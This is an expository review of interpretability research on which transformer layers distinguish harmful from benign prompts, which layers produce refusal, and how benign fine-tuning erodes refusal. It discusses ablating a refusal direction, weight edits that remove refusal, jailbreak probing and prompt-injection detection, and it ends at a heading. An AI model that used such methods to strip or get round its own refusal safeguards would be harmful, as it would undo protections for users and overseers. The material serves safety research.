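# Where transformer layers separate harmful from benign requests, and why fine-tuning changes the late layers most

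## Layers, fine-tuning and the claim about late layers

Chat models are large language models trained to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. Harmful and harmless requests produce different patterns of numbers inside the model, and these patterns change from layer to layer. Researchers want to know at which layers the two kinds of request become distinguishable, and at which layers the difference turns into a refusal. They also want to know how further training changes those layers, because companies routinely adapt finished models to their own data, and a model can stop refusing harmful requests even when that data is entirely harmless. One explanation is that the late layers hold the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, and that further training changes those layers most. This explanation combines several claims that need to be tested separately.

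### How a prompt passes through the layers

Most large language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture for such models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. To make a prediction, the model first looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, a long list of numbers, for every token in its vocabulary. Each layer in turn then revises the vectors of the prompt's tokens. Gaperon-8B, a model analyzed in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

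A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector that the layer outputs for that token. A 20-token prompt in a 32-layer model therefore has 640 hidden states, not counting the vectors that enter the first layer.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can take up something from "rob" earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward part, often called the MLP, then works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts in one line:

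$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and the two $\Delta$ terms are the updates. After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state, multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and information passes between layers only through it. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so something added at layer 5 can still be there at layer 30. A change in what layer 5 adds can persist in the same way, so two models can differ in their late hidden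 states even though their late layers are identical.

Models differ in their number of layers, so researchers often compare positions by relative depth, which is a layer's number, counted from the input, as a percentage of the total. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 20 of 40 are both at 50%. "Late" and "deep" both mean near the output.

Studies of refusal usually examine the hidden state of the prompt's last token. Attention in these models lets a token take in information only from the tokens before it. As Kulumba and colleagues point out, the last position is therefore the only one with access to the whole input, and the model uses the hidden state there to compute the next token, which begins the response, whether or not it is a refusal.

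"Last token" can mean two positions, because chat software wraps the user's request in a template, a few fixed tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) read the hidden state at both positions in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. At the last token of the request, the whole request is in context but the answer is still a few tokens away. At the last token of the template, the model computes the first token of its answer. In Llama models the template ends in a line break, so the reply begins from the hidden state of a token with no content of its own.

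### Gradients, fine-tuning and LoRA

The numbers in the matrices that compute all these updates are the model's weights, and an 8-billion-parameter model has about 8 billion of them. Training adjusts the weights so as to lower a loss, a single number that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. For examples that pair a prompt $x$ with a desired answer $y$, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, give the standard form:

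$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, and $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the desired answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. A desired token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to the answers in the training data.

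The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. In the simplest scheme, a training step moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Backpropagation computes the gradient one layer at a time, starting from the output. Each layer's weights have their own portion of the gradient, and the length of that portion measures how sensitive the training loss is to small changes in those weights. A large gradient does not necessarily produce a large step, because the common optimiser AdamW divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, which evens out much of the difference between layers.

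Fine-tuning applies this procedure to an already trained model with a smaller, more specific dataset. The loss above depends only on the answers in the new data. It has no term for preserving refusals or anything else the model could do before, so training can change the weights in any way that makes the new answers more probable.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to chosen weight matrices. Where a layer used a matrix $W$ of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, it now uses $W + BA$. The trained matrices are $B$, with 4,096 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$, with $r$ rows and 4,096 columns. At rank $r = 16$, the value in Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs, $A$ and $B$ together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Practitioners usually attach these additions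 to layers throughout the model, so LoRA restricts how a layer can change but does not by itself concentrate change in early or late layers.

### Refusal, guard models and benign fine-tuning

Initial training on web-scale text teaches a model to continue text, whether the continuation helps or harms anyone. Developers then align the model with the behaviour they want. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, name two common techniques: instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that human raters prefer. Safety training is the part of alignment that teaches a model to refuse, or explicitly decline, harmful requests.

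The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses. It can fall without the model giving more harmful help, because the model may instead lecture, offer a safe alternative or produce nonsense. Cao and colleagues therefore label each answer as refusal, deflection, compliance or incoherent text, and count only compliance as harmful.

Some systems add a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Examples are LlamaGuard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian. A guard model outputs a label for other software to act on, whereas a chat model writes a reply to a person. Both are transformers that have to distinguish harmful from harmless content, but a finding about one may well not hold for the other.

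*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual commercial sequence, in which a provider aligns a model and then fine-tunes it on data that a customer uploads. The provider does not normally repeat the alignment afterwards, because doing so for every customer would cost too much and might spoil the customisation. In benign fine-tuning, none of the customer's data are harmful.

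Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on benign data can also make a model less safe. They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for a single pass over Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. When the models were instead trained on 100 explicitly harmful examples, the shares were 91.8% and 80.0%. Qi and colleagues suggested that benign fine-tuning might have this effect because the model forgets earlier safety training or because being helpful conflicts with being harmless, but they did not decide between the two explanations.

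In November 2026 Cao and colleagues reported a much larger experiment, with 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models and five benign datasets. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. The effect depended a good deal on the dataset. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally refuses to explain how to rob a bank. After 200 training steps on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it begins its answer with a plan for the robbery, but after the same amount of training on mathematical word problems, it still refuses.

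How much training changes a model's behaviour also depends on the method. Elcock and colleagues adapted four models to mathematics and programming and tracked 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusal. Fine-tuning with the loss given above shifted the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points, up or down. Reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers shifted them by 1.53 points.

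### The late-layer account and its four claims

*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why training on everyday instructions can affect refusal. The researchers fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples and compared their hidden states before and after. One model went from refusing 85% of harmful prompts to refusing none. The movement of hidden states, which they call drift, was concentrated in "deep layers (65–100% depth)", a pattern they describe as consistent with "safety-relevant representations residing in late transformer layers". The paper concludes that task gradients act disproportionately on these concentrated safety representations. On this account, the model loses the boundary between harmful and benign requests because that boundary lies in the late layers, where training on a new task has the most effect.

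The depth labels do not match the layers' actual relative depth. In WildGuard, which has 32 layers, "65%" refers to layer 24, whose relative depth is 75%. The remark about gradients concerns directions within the hidden states, not layers. It applies specifically to late layers only if the safety-relevant directions are found there and not in earlier layers.

The account then contains four claims, and each calls for its own kind of measurement.

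1. Harm is decodable late. A simple classifier trained on hidden states, known as a linear probe, can separate harmful from benign prompts at late layers, and does so worse or not at all at early ones.
2. Refusal is produced late. Intervening on the late layers switches refusal on or off, and intervening on earlier layers does not.
3. Hidden states move most late. For the same prompts, the difference between the original and the fine-tuned model is largest near the output.
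4. Gradients are largest late. During fine-tuning, the loss pushes hardest on the weights of the late layers.

The word "residing" could mean that a probe can decode information from a layer or that the information there affects the output, and either can be true without the other. Cao and colleagues stress that a probe shows what information is available in the hidden states, which may be more than the model uses. A probe can also miss information the model does use. Kulumba and colleagues studied a model in which a planted Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. In much of the second half of the network, probes for French classify the hidden state as English, yet corrupting the last position at any of those layers prevents the switch.

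A hypothetical 32-layer model illustrates the other gaps. Suppose layer 8 adds a component to the last token's residual stream that marks the bank-robbery request as harmful, and no later layer removes it. A probe can then identify the request as harmful at layer 8 and also at layer 31. Suppose layer 14 responds to the mark by adding a component that makes "I can't" the most likely opening, and the remaining layers pass this along. Harmfulness can still be decoded in this model's late layers, even though the refusal arises in the first half.

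If fine-tuning changes only the weights of layer 14, so that it adds less of the refusal component, the hidden states up to layer 13 stay the same. They differ from layer 14 on, and if the later layers compute different updates as a result, the difference can grow through layer 32. The signal that marks a request as harmful may remain intact. The hidden states then change most in the last layers even though no weights there have changed, so someone who measured only the change in hidden states would look for the damage in the wrong layers.

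Large gradients in the last layers would not show that fine-tuning changes the separation between harmful and benign prompts either. New training data might produce the largest gradients in layers 30 to 32 simply because the data requires a different writing style. If the resulting update shifted the hidden states of all prompts by the same vector, drift would be large but the distance between the harmful and benign groups would stay the same.

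Freezing the last ten layers would not protect the hypothetical model, because its refusals disappeared through a change at layer 14. Penalising changes in the late hidden states during training might still protect it, because the penalty's gradient reaches back to layer 14.

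## At what depth harmful and benign prompts can be told apart

The claim that harm is decodable in late layers is the easiest of the four to test, because testing it requires no fine-tuning or intervention. A researcher collects harmful and benign prompts, records the hidden states they produce at every layer, and checks at which layers a simple classifier can tell the two kinds apart. Across studies, the layer that separates the prompts best ranges from layer 3 of 32 to the last, and much of this variation comes from the choice of prompts, tokens and scoring rule.

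### Training and scoring a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. In logistic regression, the usual choice, an S-shaped function then turns this score into a probability:

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid h_\ell)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_\ell\cdot h_\ell+b_\ell)}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $w_\ell$ is the probe's weight vector and $b_\ell$ is its constant term. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. Training changes only $w_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, not the language model. The loss is cross-entropy, the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. Researchers train a separate probe for each layer and plot the results against depth. Some studies skip the optimisation and set $w_\ell$ to the mean harmful hidden state minus the mean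 benign one.

Probes are deliberately simple. More complex classifiers may score higher, but *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) points out that they may do so with features that the network itself does not use.

Even a linear probe can overfit. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) used 450 prompts and hidden states of 3,584 numbers. With so many more numbers than prompts, some weight vector will almost always classify the training prompts perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and score the probe on prompts it was not trained on. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the prompts into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been tested on.

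The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher probe score than a random benign one:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}\mathbf{1}\,[\,s_i>s_j\,]$$

The $s_i$ are the scores of the $n_+$ harmful prompts and the $s_j$ those of the $n_-$ benign prompts. The bracket equals 1 if the harmful prompt scores higher and 0 otherwise. With 200 prompts of each kind there are 40,000 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.97 means 1,200 of them are in the wrong order. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

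AUROC depends only on how prompts are ranked, but a working filter also needs a threshold, and a high AUROC can hide poor performance at the threshold that matters. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter guard model. It had an AUROC of 0.939 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a threshold that flagged 1% of benign ones.

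A probe also needs one vector per prompt. Most studies use the last token's hidden state. Others average the hidden states of all tokens or take each coordinate's largest value across them.

### Studies that find the best layers late

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present *NeuroBreak*, a visual tool for studying jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. They trained a logistic probe at each layer on 3,600 examples from a jailbreak version of SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, and tested it on 400 more. Accuracy was lowest in the shallow layers (76%) and peaked in later ones (93%). They concluded that early layers capture limited semantic information, while deeper layers encode harmful features that a linear classifier can separate well.

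The rise is real, but the task differs from distinguishing openly harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues' displays of the probe results contrast successful attacks with failed ones, so the probes may partly predict whether the model will comply. That prediction should become easier near the output, regardless of how the harm signal changes. When a security researcher used the tool on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, successful and failed attacks diverged in the middle layers, and the researcher singled out layer 11 of 32 as the critical decision point.

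Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, report some of the peaks closest to the output. They probed four instruction-tuned models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters at the last token of social media posts, some about self-harm and some not. AUROC increased towards the output in all four models. The paper gives the best layer as 93 to 97% of depth, but the best layers it lists are always the last or second-last, which is 96 to 100%. The best AUROC was 0.70 to 0.82 on a dataset with much figurative language and 0.92 to 0.97 on one with cleaner labels.

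Two details weaken this as evidence that the distinction itself forms late. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros also measured the gap between the average self-harm post and the average control post, relative to the spread within each group. In Llama 3.2-3B, that gap was widest at layer 14 of 28, although the probe kept improving until layer 27. They also didn't scale the hidden states before training the probe. Balani and Panda warn that, with few examples and many dimensions, this makes the penalty on large weights behave erratically from one layer to the next. The result also may not carry over to refusal, because a post about one's own distress differs from a request for help with a crime.

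A third study gives unclear support for late layers because the depth it states doesn't match the layers it lists. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) built probes that flag malicious inputs to AI agents. They used 13 benchmarks and always tested a probe on one it had not been trained on, which is a harder and more realistic test than most. They report reading the hidden states at about two thirds of depth, "where the malicious/benign distinction is most linearly accessible". However, the layers they list for Llama-3.1-8B are 27 and 31 of 32, or 84% and 97% of depth.

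David and Fomin compared only two layers in each model, so their results cannot show which layer separates harmful from benign prompts best. Their main experiment adds a short instruction after the user's message before reading the hidden state. Without that instruction, the earlier layer had the higher AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons across three models and four ways of combining tokens. On Llama the advantage was 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Harmful and benign prompts can evidently still be told apart in the very late layers, but this evidence suggests those layers are not the best place to do it.

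### Studies that find the distinction earlier

Zhou, Yu and colleagues reported in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) that models separate malicious from normal prompts within the first few layers. They trained two weak classifiers, a linear one and a small neural network, on the last token's hidden state at every layer. The models came from five families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy was close to chance at the embedding, before the first layer, but approached 80% after one layer and exceeded 95% after a few more. It rose in much the same way in chat models and in base models, which have had initial training on text but no alignment. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn ethical concepts during that initial training and that alignment connects those concepts to refusals.

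The classifier performs at chance at the embedding partly because of the method. It reads the last token, which in the chat format is the same template token for every prompt. A token's embedding does not depend on what came before it, so the classifier gets an identical vector each time. The words that reveal a harmful request are at earlier positions, and no attention layer has yet moved information from them to the last one. Adding jailbreaks as a third class made the task harder, and the linear classifier needed slightly more layers. On Llama-3-70B-Instruct, it reached 72% accuracy after the first layer and 97% after the sixth of 80.

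*Representation Noising* (2024), a paper on a defence against harmful fine-tuning, trained probes on the hidden states of Llama-2-7b-chat, averaged over all tokens. The 15,000 training examples came from BeaverTails, a collection of questions with safe and unsafe answers. The probes did best in the middle layers and very poorly in the earlier ones. This contradicts Zhou and colleagues about the first few layers, but it doesn't support the view that the distinction belongs to the last third either. The data may explain the conflict. Zhou and colleagues took malicious prompts from published test sets and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write the normal ones, so the two groups differed in topic and style. In the BeaverTails experiment, both classes came from the same collection.

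Llorente-Saguer has the broadest set of curves, covering 12 small models from four families. In three families, AUROC exceeded 0.92 from the early layers and stayed high to the end. In the fourth, Qwen2.5, it fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20 of 24 before recovering. This dip appeared with the standard probe, which projects the hidden state onto a direction. When Llorente-Saguer instead used the angle between the hidden state and a reference direction, AUROC stayed above 0.95 through the same layers, so the hidden states there still distinguished harmful from benign prompts.

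The best layer for detecting prompt injection also varies between models. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads while working, such as a web page. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) compares real injections with otherwise identical clean texts in six models. The middle layer was best for three. For two others, its AUROC was 0.04 below the best layer's, and for Qwen3.5, whose best layers are early, it was 0.08 below. The very first layers transferred worst to new applications.

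### Why the best layer can mislead

When a curve is nearly flat, tiny differences determine which layer scores highest. In Llorente-Saguer's results for Qwen3.5-0.8B, the selection procedure picked layer 10 of 24 (42% of depth) for the base model and layer 22 (92%) for the aligned one. But the harm signal was still strong at layer 10 after alignment, and layer 22 was not the aligned model's best layer. The mean-difference direction from layer 10 of the base model reached an AUROC of 0.988 when applied to the aligned model at the same layer, while the aligned model's own direction at layer 22 reached only 0.964. The procedure chose layers using 100 easy prompts, on which many layers probably scored close to 1.

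The choice of token moves the best layer too. Llorente-Saguer repeated the selection on four aligned models with different ways of turning a prompt into one vector, and with or without the chat template:

| Model | Number of layers | Largest values over tokens, no template | Largest values over tokens, template | Last token, no template | Last token, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
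| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 24 | 22 | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 26 | 19 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

Switching from the leftmost method to the rightmost moves the selected layer earlier in Qwen2.5, from 92% to 50% of depth, but later in Llama, from 31% to 69%. A comparison between two studies that used different tokens is therefore weak evidence about the models.

A more serious problem is that many test sets can be separated by punctuation or vocabulary alone. Many studies take their harmful prompts from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, and their benign prompts from Alpaca. All the AdvBench prompts end with a full stop, and hardly any of the Alpaca prompts do. Llorente-Saguer found that this difference alone separates the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99, and so removed the full stops before probing. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and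 colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.992 on AdvBench and Alpaca for a bag-of-words classifier, which weighs the words in a prompt, ignores their order and uses no language model. A probe that reaches 0.99 at layer 3 on such data may therefore be detecting words such as "bomb" rather than harmfulness.

In an exploratory LessWrong post, Maruyama and Pace describe probing OLMo 3 7B at 39 points in its training, with harmful prompts from BeaverTails and benign ones from Alpaca. AUROC was already about 0.9 near the random starting weights, when the model could not have learned anything about harm. When they had a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning, AUROC at the early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. It recovered unevenly as training continued, so the trained model does seem to represent something beyond the prompts' vocabulary.

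Balani and Panda asked whether harder benign prompts change which layer best separates harmful from benign requests. They used AdvBench and Alpaca for the easy condition and XSTest for the hard one. XSTest combines 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, with 200 unsafe prompts. (They describe both groups as safe, apparently by mistake.) They probed the last token in two aligned models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the best layer moved from 13 of 28 on easy prompts to 23 on hard ones, or from 46% to 82% of depth. In Aya-Expanse-8B, it moved from layer 3 of 32 to layer 20, or from 9% to 63%.

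This is the best support for a later location among the studies here. It makes sense because a model can register a dangerous word after one or two layers but needs more computation to work out that "kill" refers to a computer program. Still, the size of the shift is uncertain. On the easy English prompts, both models reached an AUROC of 1.000, and if several layers tie, common software returns the earliest. On the hard prompts, the selected layers reached 0.997 and 0.998, but the tables give AUROC only at the selected layers, so earlier layers might do almost as well. Balani and Panda checked that prompt length could not separate the hard prompts (AUROC 0.534), but they did not report whether the words alone could.

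The gap between easy and hard prompts was much larger when Balani and Panda trained the probe in English and applied it to translations. In Amharic, AUROC on Qwen was 0.977 with easy prompts but 0.561, barely above chance, with hard ones, so a near-perfect score on easy prompts doesn't show that the probe can separate hard ones.

Probes detect more than keywords. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes clearly outperformed word matching on prompts designed to defeat it, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29 to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

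The studies also use different labels. AdvBench prompts count as harmful because people wrote them as harmful instructions. In their main comparison, Lee and colleagues called a prompt harmful if its recorded responses had been rated unsafe. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros labelled the topic of a post. The layer that best separates one set of labels may not be the best for another.

### How much of the signal comes from alignment

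If safety training created the harm signal, a base model should lack it. Lee and colleagues tested this by comparing the aligned and base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-2-13B. They avoided the AdvBench problem by taking all 400 prompts, half of them harmful, from one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. Both versions of each model received the same tokens, including the chat template, so only the weights differed. The probes read the last token at roughly 30%, 45%, 60% and 75% of depth.

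| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Bag of words, no language model | 0.834 to 0.846 |
| Probe on a never-aligned base model | 0.907 to 0.944 |
| Probe on an aligned model | 0.946 to 0.976 |

A bag-of-words classifier achieves most of the improvement over chance seen in this table. Pretraining adds to this, since the weakest base-model result is 0.061 above the best bag-of-words result. Alignment adds another 0.026 to 0.043. This gain is small but consistent, as the aligned model scored higher in all 12 comparisons. Most of the information a probe uses in an aligned chat model was therefore present before the model was trained to refuse.

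The gain from alignment does not grow with depth either, although it should under the late-layer account. In Llama it was 0.043 at the shallowest of the four layers and 0.027 at the deepest, and in both OLMo pairs it was slightly smaller at 75% depth than at 30%. Lee and colleagues did not probe the final quarter of the network in this comparison, so some extra separation could appear there, but the aligned models' curves show little sign of it. In the aligned Llama model, AUROC was 0.972 at layer 14 and 0.965 at layer 24.

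### What a readable layer implies

Harmful and benign requests can be told apart in earlier layers as well as late ones, at least when the harmful requests are ordinary ones in English, so the late-layer account is only partly right. On easy prompts a few layers are enough, and on better-matched prompts the middle layers do about as well as later ones. When the model has to sort out a misleading word, the best layer may well be at 60 to 80% of depth, but the evidence for this comes from two models. None of these curves comes from a guard model, the type in which Hossain and colleagues found drift concentrated in deep layers.

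A rising probe curve shows that the distinction between harmful and benign prompts has reached the token under study in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. It does not show where the model stores that information. No layer can add information about the prompt, because each one computes its output only from the output of the layer below, and the first layer starts from the tokens. Layers move information between positions and change its form. A low score can therefore mean that the information is at another token or in another form, as with the angle-based scores in Qwen2.5.

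High scores in late layers are weak evidence that the distinction arises there, because the residual stream may have carried the signal up from an early layer. The layer where scores first rise is more informative than the layer where they peak, provided that the harmful and benign test prompts cannot be told apart by their words alone.

Even when the curve is flat and a model keeps two groups apart at every depth, the direction that separates them can change. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros found that the self-harm directions from the first and last thirds of a network had an average cosine similarity of only 0.14 to 0.38, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

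Even within a single layer, probes can find different harm directions. In Llorente-Saguer's four aligned models, the direction computed from the last token was about 73 degrees from the one computed from the largest values over all tokens. Removing the last-token direction from the hidden states changed the other method's AUROC by at most 0.02. Protecting or deleting the direction found by one probe would therefore leave the other largely unchanged.

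Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model acts on the information the probe detects. Llorente-Saguer also tested versions of the models whose weights others had edited to remove the ability to refuse. The probes' AUROC stayed within 0.003 of its value on the unedited aligned models.

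## At what depth refusal is produced

Probes cannot show which layers produce refusal, so researchers change something inside the model and check whether its answers change. Probes and interventions can give different results. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* compares three directions in the residual stream of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model. The refusal direction gave the cleanest linear separation of the three, but its causal effect was brittle.

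### Three kinds of intervention

The least selective method is to scale a layer's weights, for example by 1.1 or 0.9, so that the layer adds a larger or smaller update to the residual stream. The researcher then counts how many more or fewer prompts the model refuses. This scales everything the layer does, including computation unrelated to safety. The effect also compounds when an update passes through several matrices in turn. In a Llama model, scaling two successive attention matrices by 1.1 each multiplies their combined output by 1.21.

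A more selective method is to change the hidden state along one direction. The usual choice is the mean-difference direction that some probes use, computed at one layer and token. Scaled to length 1, it serves as the refusal direction $r$. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the two standard operations on a hidden state $x$:

$$x' = x + \alpha r \qquad\qquad x' = x - (x\cdot r)\,r$$

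The first, called steering, adds the direction with strength $\alpha$. The second, called ablation, removes only the component of $x$ along $r$.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that a single direction in a model's activations can control refusal. The chat models they tested normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Removing the direction made the models produce unsafe answers, and adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. But the researchers removed it at every layer and token position, so the result doesn't show which layers produce it.

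Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of the model into another. The model processes a harmful prompt, and at one layer the researcher replaces its hidden state with the one from a harmless prompt. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measures the effect of patching layer $\ell$ as

$$\Delta^{(\ell)}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{harmful}}}{D_{\text{harmless}}-D_{\text{harmful}}}$$

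where $D$ is the model's score for the likeliest refusal token minus its score for the likeliest compliance token. If $D$ is 6 on the harmful prompt, −4 on the harmless one and 1 after patching, the effect is 0.5, so the patch has taken the model halfway from refusing to complying.

After the last layer, the final token's hidden state fully determines the next token, so patching it there always transfers the first word of the answer, regardless of which layer determined whether to refuse. A successful patch at layer 30 of 32 is therefore weak evidence of where refusal arises. The earliest layer at which patching the final token works is much more informative.

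### How Li, Yao and colleagues find safety layers

The best-known attempt to locate refusal is *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, by Li, Yao and colleagues (2025). They describe a short run of consecutive middle layers, which they call safety layers, as crucial for distinguishing malicious requests from normal ones. They first look for the layers where the two kinds of request start to diverge, then use weight scaling to determine where the run begins and ends.

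In the first stage, the model processes 100 normal and 100 malicious questions, and the researchers record the last token's hidden state after every layer. They then draw random pairs of prompts. Some pairs contain two normal questions and others one normal and one malicious question. For each pair and layer they compute the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(h_a,h_b)=\frac{h_a\cdot h_b}{\lVert h_a\rVert\,\lVert h_b\rVert}$$

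The researchers average the similarities over pairs, which gives one curve for normal-normal pairs and one for normal-malicious pairs. They also convert the similarities to angles and plot the average difference between the two kinds of pair.

The similarity curves for normal-normal and normal-malicious pairs overlap for the first few layers. The normal-malicious pairs then become less similar than the normal-normal pairs, and the gap widens quickly over several layers before leveling off. The layers where the gap opens and widens are the first estimate of the safety layers.

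The probes separated harmful prompts after only a few layers, but the gap in cosine similarity may open well after that, because it depends on how large the difference is relative to the rest of the hidden state. Suppose every normal prompt gives the same vector of length 10, and every malicious prompt adds a component of length 1 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between a normal and a malicious prompt is then 0.995, and the curves look almost identical. If a later layer increases the extra component to length 5, the similarity falls to 0.89. A probe could separate the two groups perfectly in both cases.

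According to Baek's slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, the researchers repeated their analysis on the pre-trained versions of their models, except Phi-3, which has no public one. They concluded that the safety layers come from alignment and are not a general property of language models. However, Lee and colleagues' probes detected harm in base models with an AUROC above 0.9. Alignment may well enlarge a difference that already exists in the base model, or add a refusal component to it.

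The second stage uses over-rejection (also called over-refusal), the refusal of harmless requests, often because they contain a word such as "kill". The researchers multiply all the weights in the estimated band by a constant and count refusals on 731 harmless prompts of this kind. They then extend the band by one layer and count again. With a constant above 1, they expect refusals to rise if the new layer is a safety layer and fall if it is not, on the theory that strengthening an irrelevant layer dilutes the influence of the relevant ones. The band ends where the count peaks. With a constant below 1, the expected effects reverse, and the band ends where the count is lowest.

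By Baek's account, the final bands are:

- layers 6 to 12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct;
- layers 6 to 14 of 32 in Llama-2-7b-chat;
- layers 6 to 11 of 18 in gemma-2b-it;
- layers 11 to 15 of 32 in Phi-3-mini.

The deepest of them ends at 61% of depth. Li, Yao and colleagues went on to freeze these layers during fine-tuning as a defence.

### Which parts of the method replicate

Two papers have replicated the first stage. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) used normal prompts from Alpaca and malicious prompts from jailbreak attacks, and the gap again began to widen in the middle layers. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested all four original models with the original malicious questions and nine other sets drawn from PKU-SafeRLHF. The curves had the same three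 phases at about the same layers every time.

The second stage did not replicate. The original code for counting refusals was not available, so Li, Su and colleagues tried keyword matching and a GPT-4 judge. The judge agreed closely with a human rater, but neither method reproduced the published refusal count for unmodified Llama 2. For Phi-3, refusals on the original prompts seemed to reach their minimum only when the scaled band extended to the last layer.

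They then replaced the original prompts with two sets from OR-Bench, a larger collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. If the method finds a property of the model, the band should end at the same layer whichever prompts the researchers use. Instead, the counts peaked when the scaled band ended at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29 in Llama 2, and at layer 13, 16 or 28 in Llama 3. The method therefore cannot identify where the band ends. A peak at layer 29 also does not mean that layer 29 produces refusal, because the researchers were scaling every layer from the start of the band up to that point.

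The published bands are therefore better evidence about where safety-related processing starts to matter than about where it stops. Techniques that pick out individual weights or neurons as important for safety have a similar problem. Li, Su and colleagues also ran each of several such techniques on ten datasets and divided the number of units selected on all ten by the number selected on at least one. This share was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, and it fell further after they excluded units that also mattered for ordinary requests.

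### LARF and the most sensitive single layer

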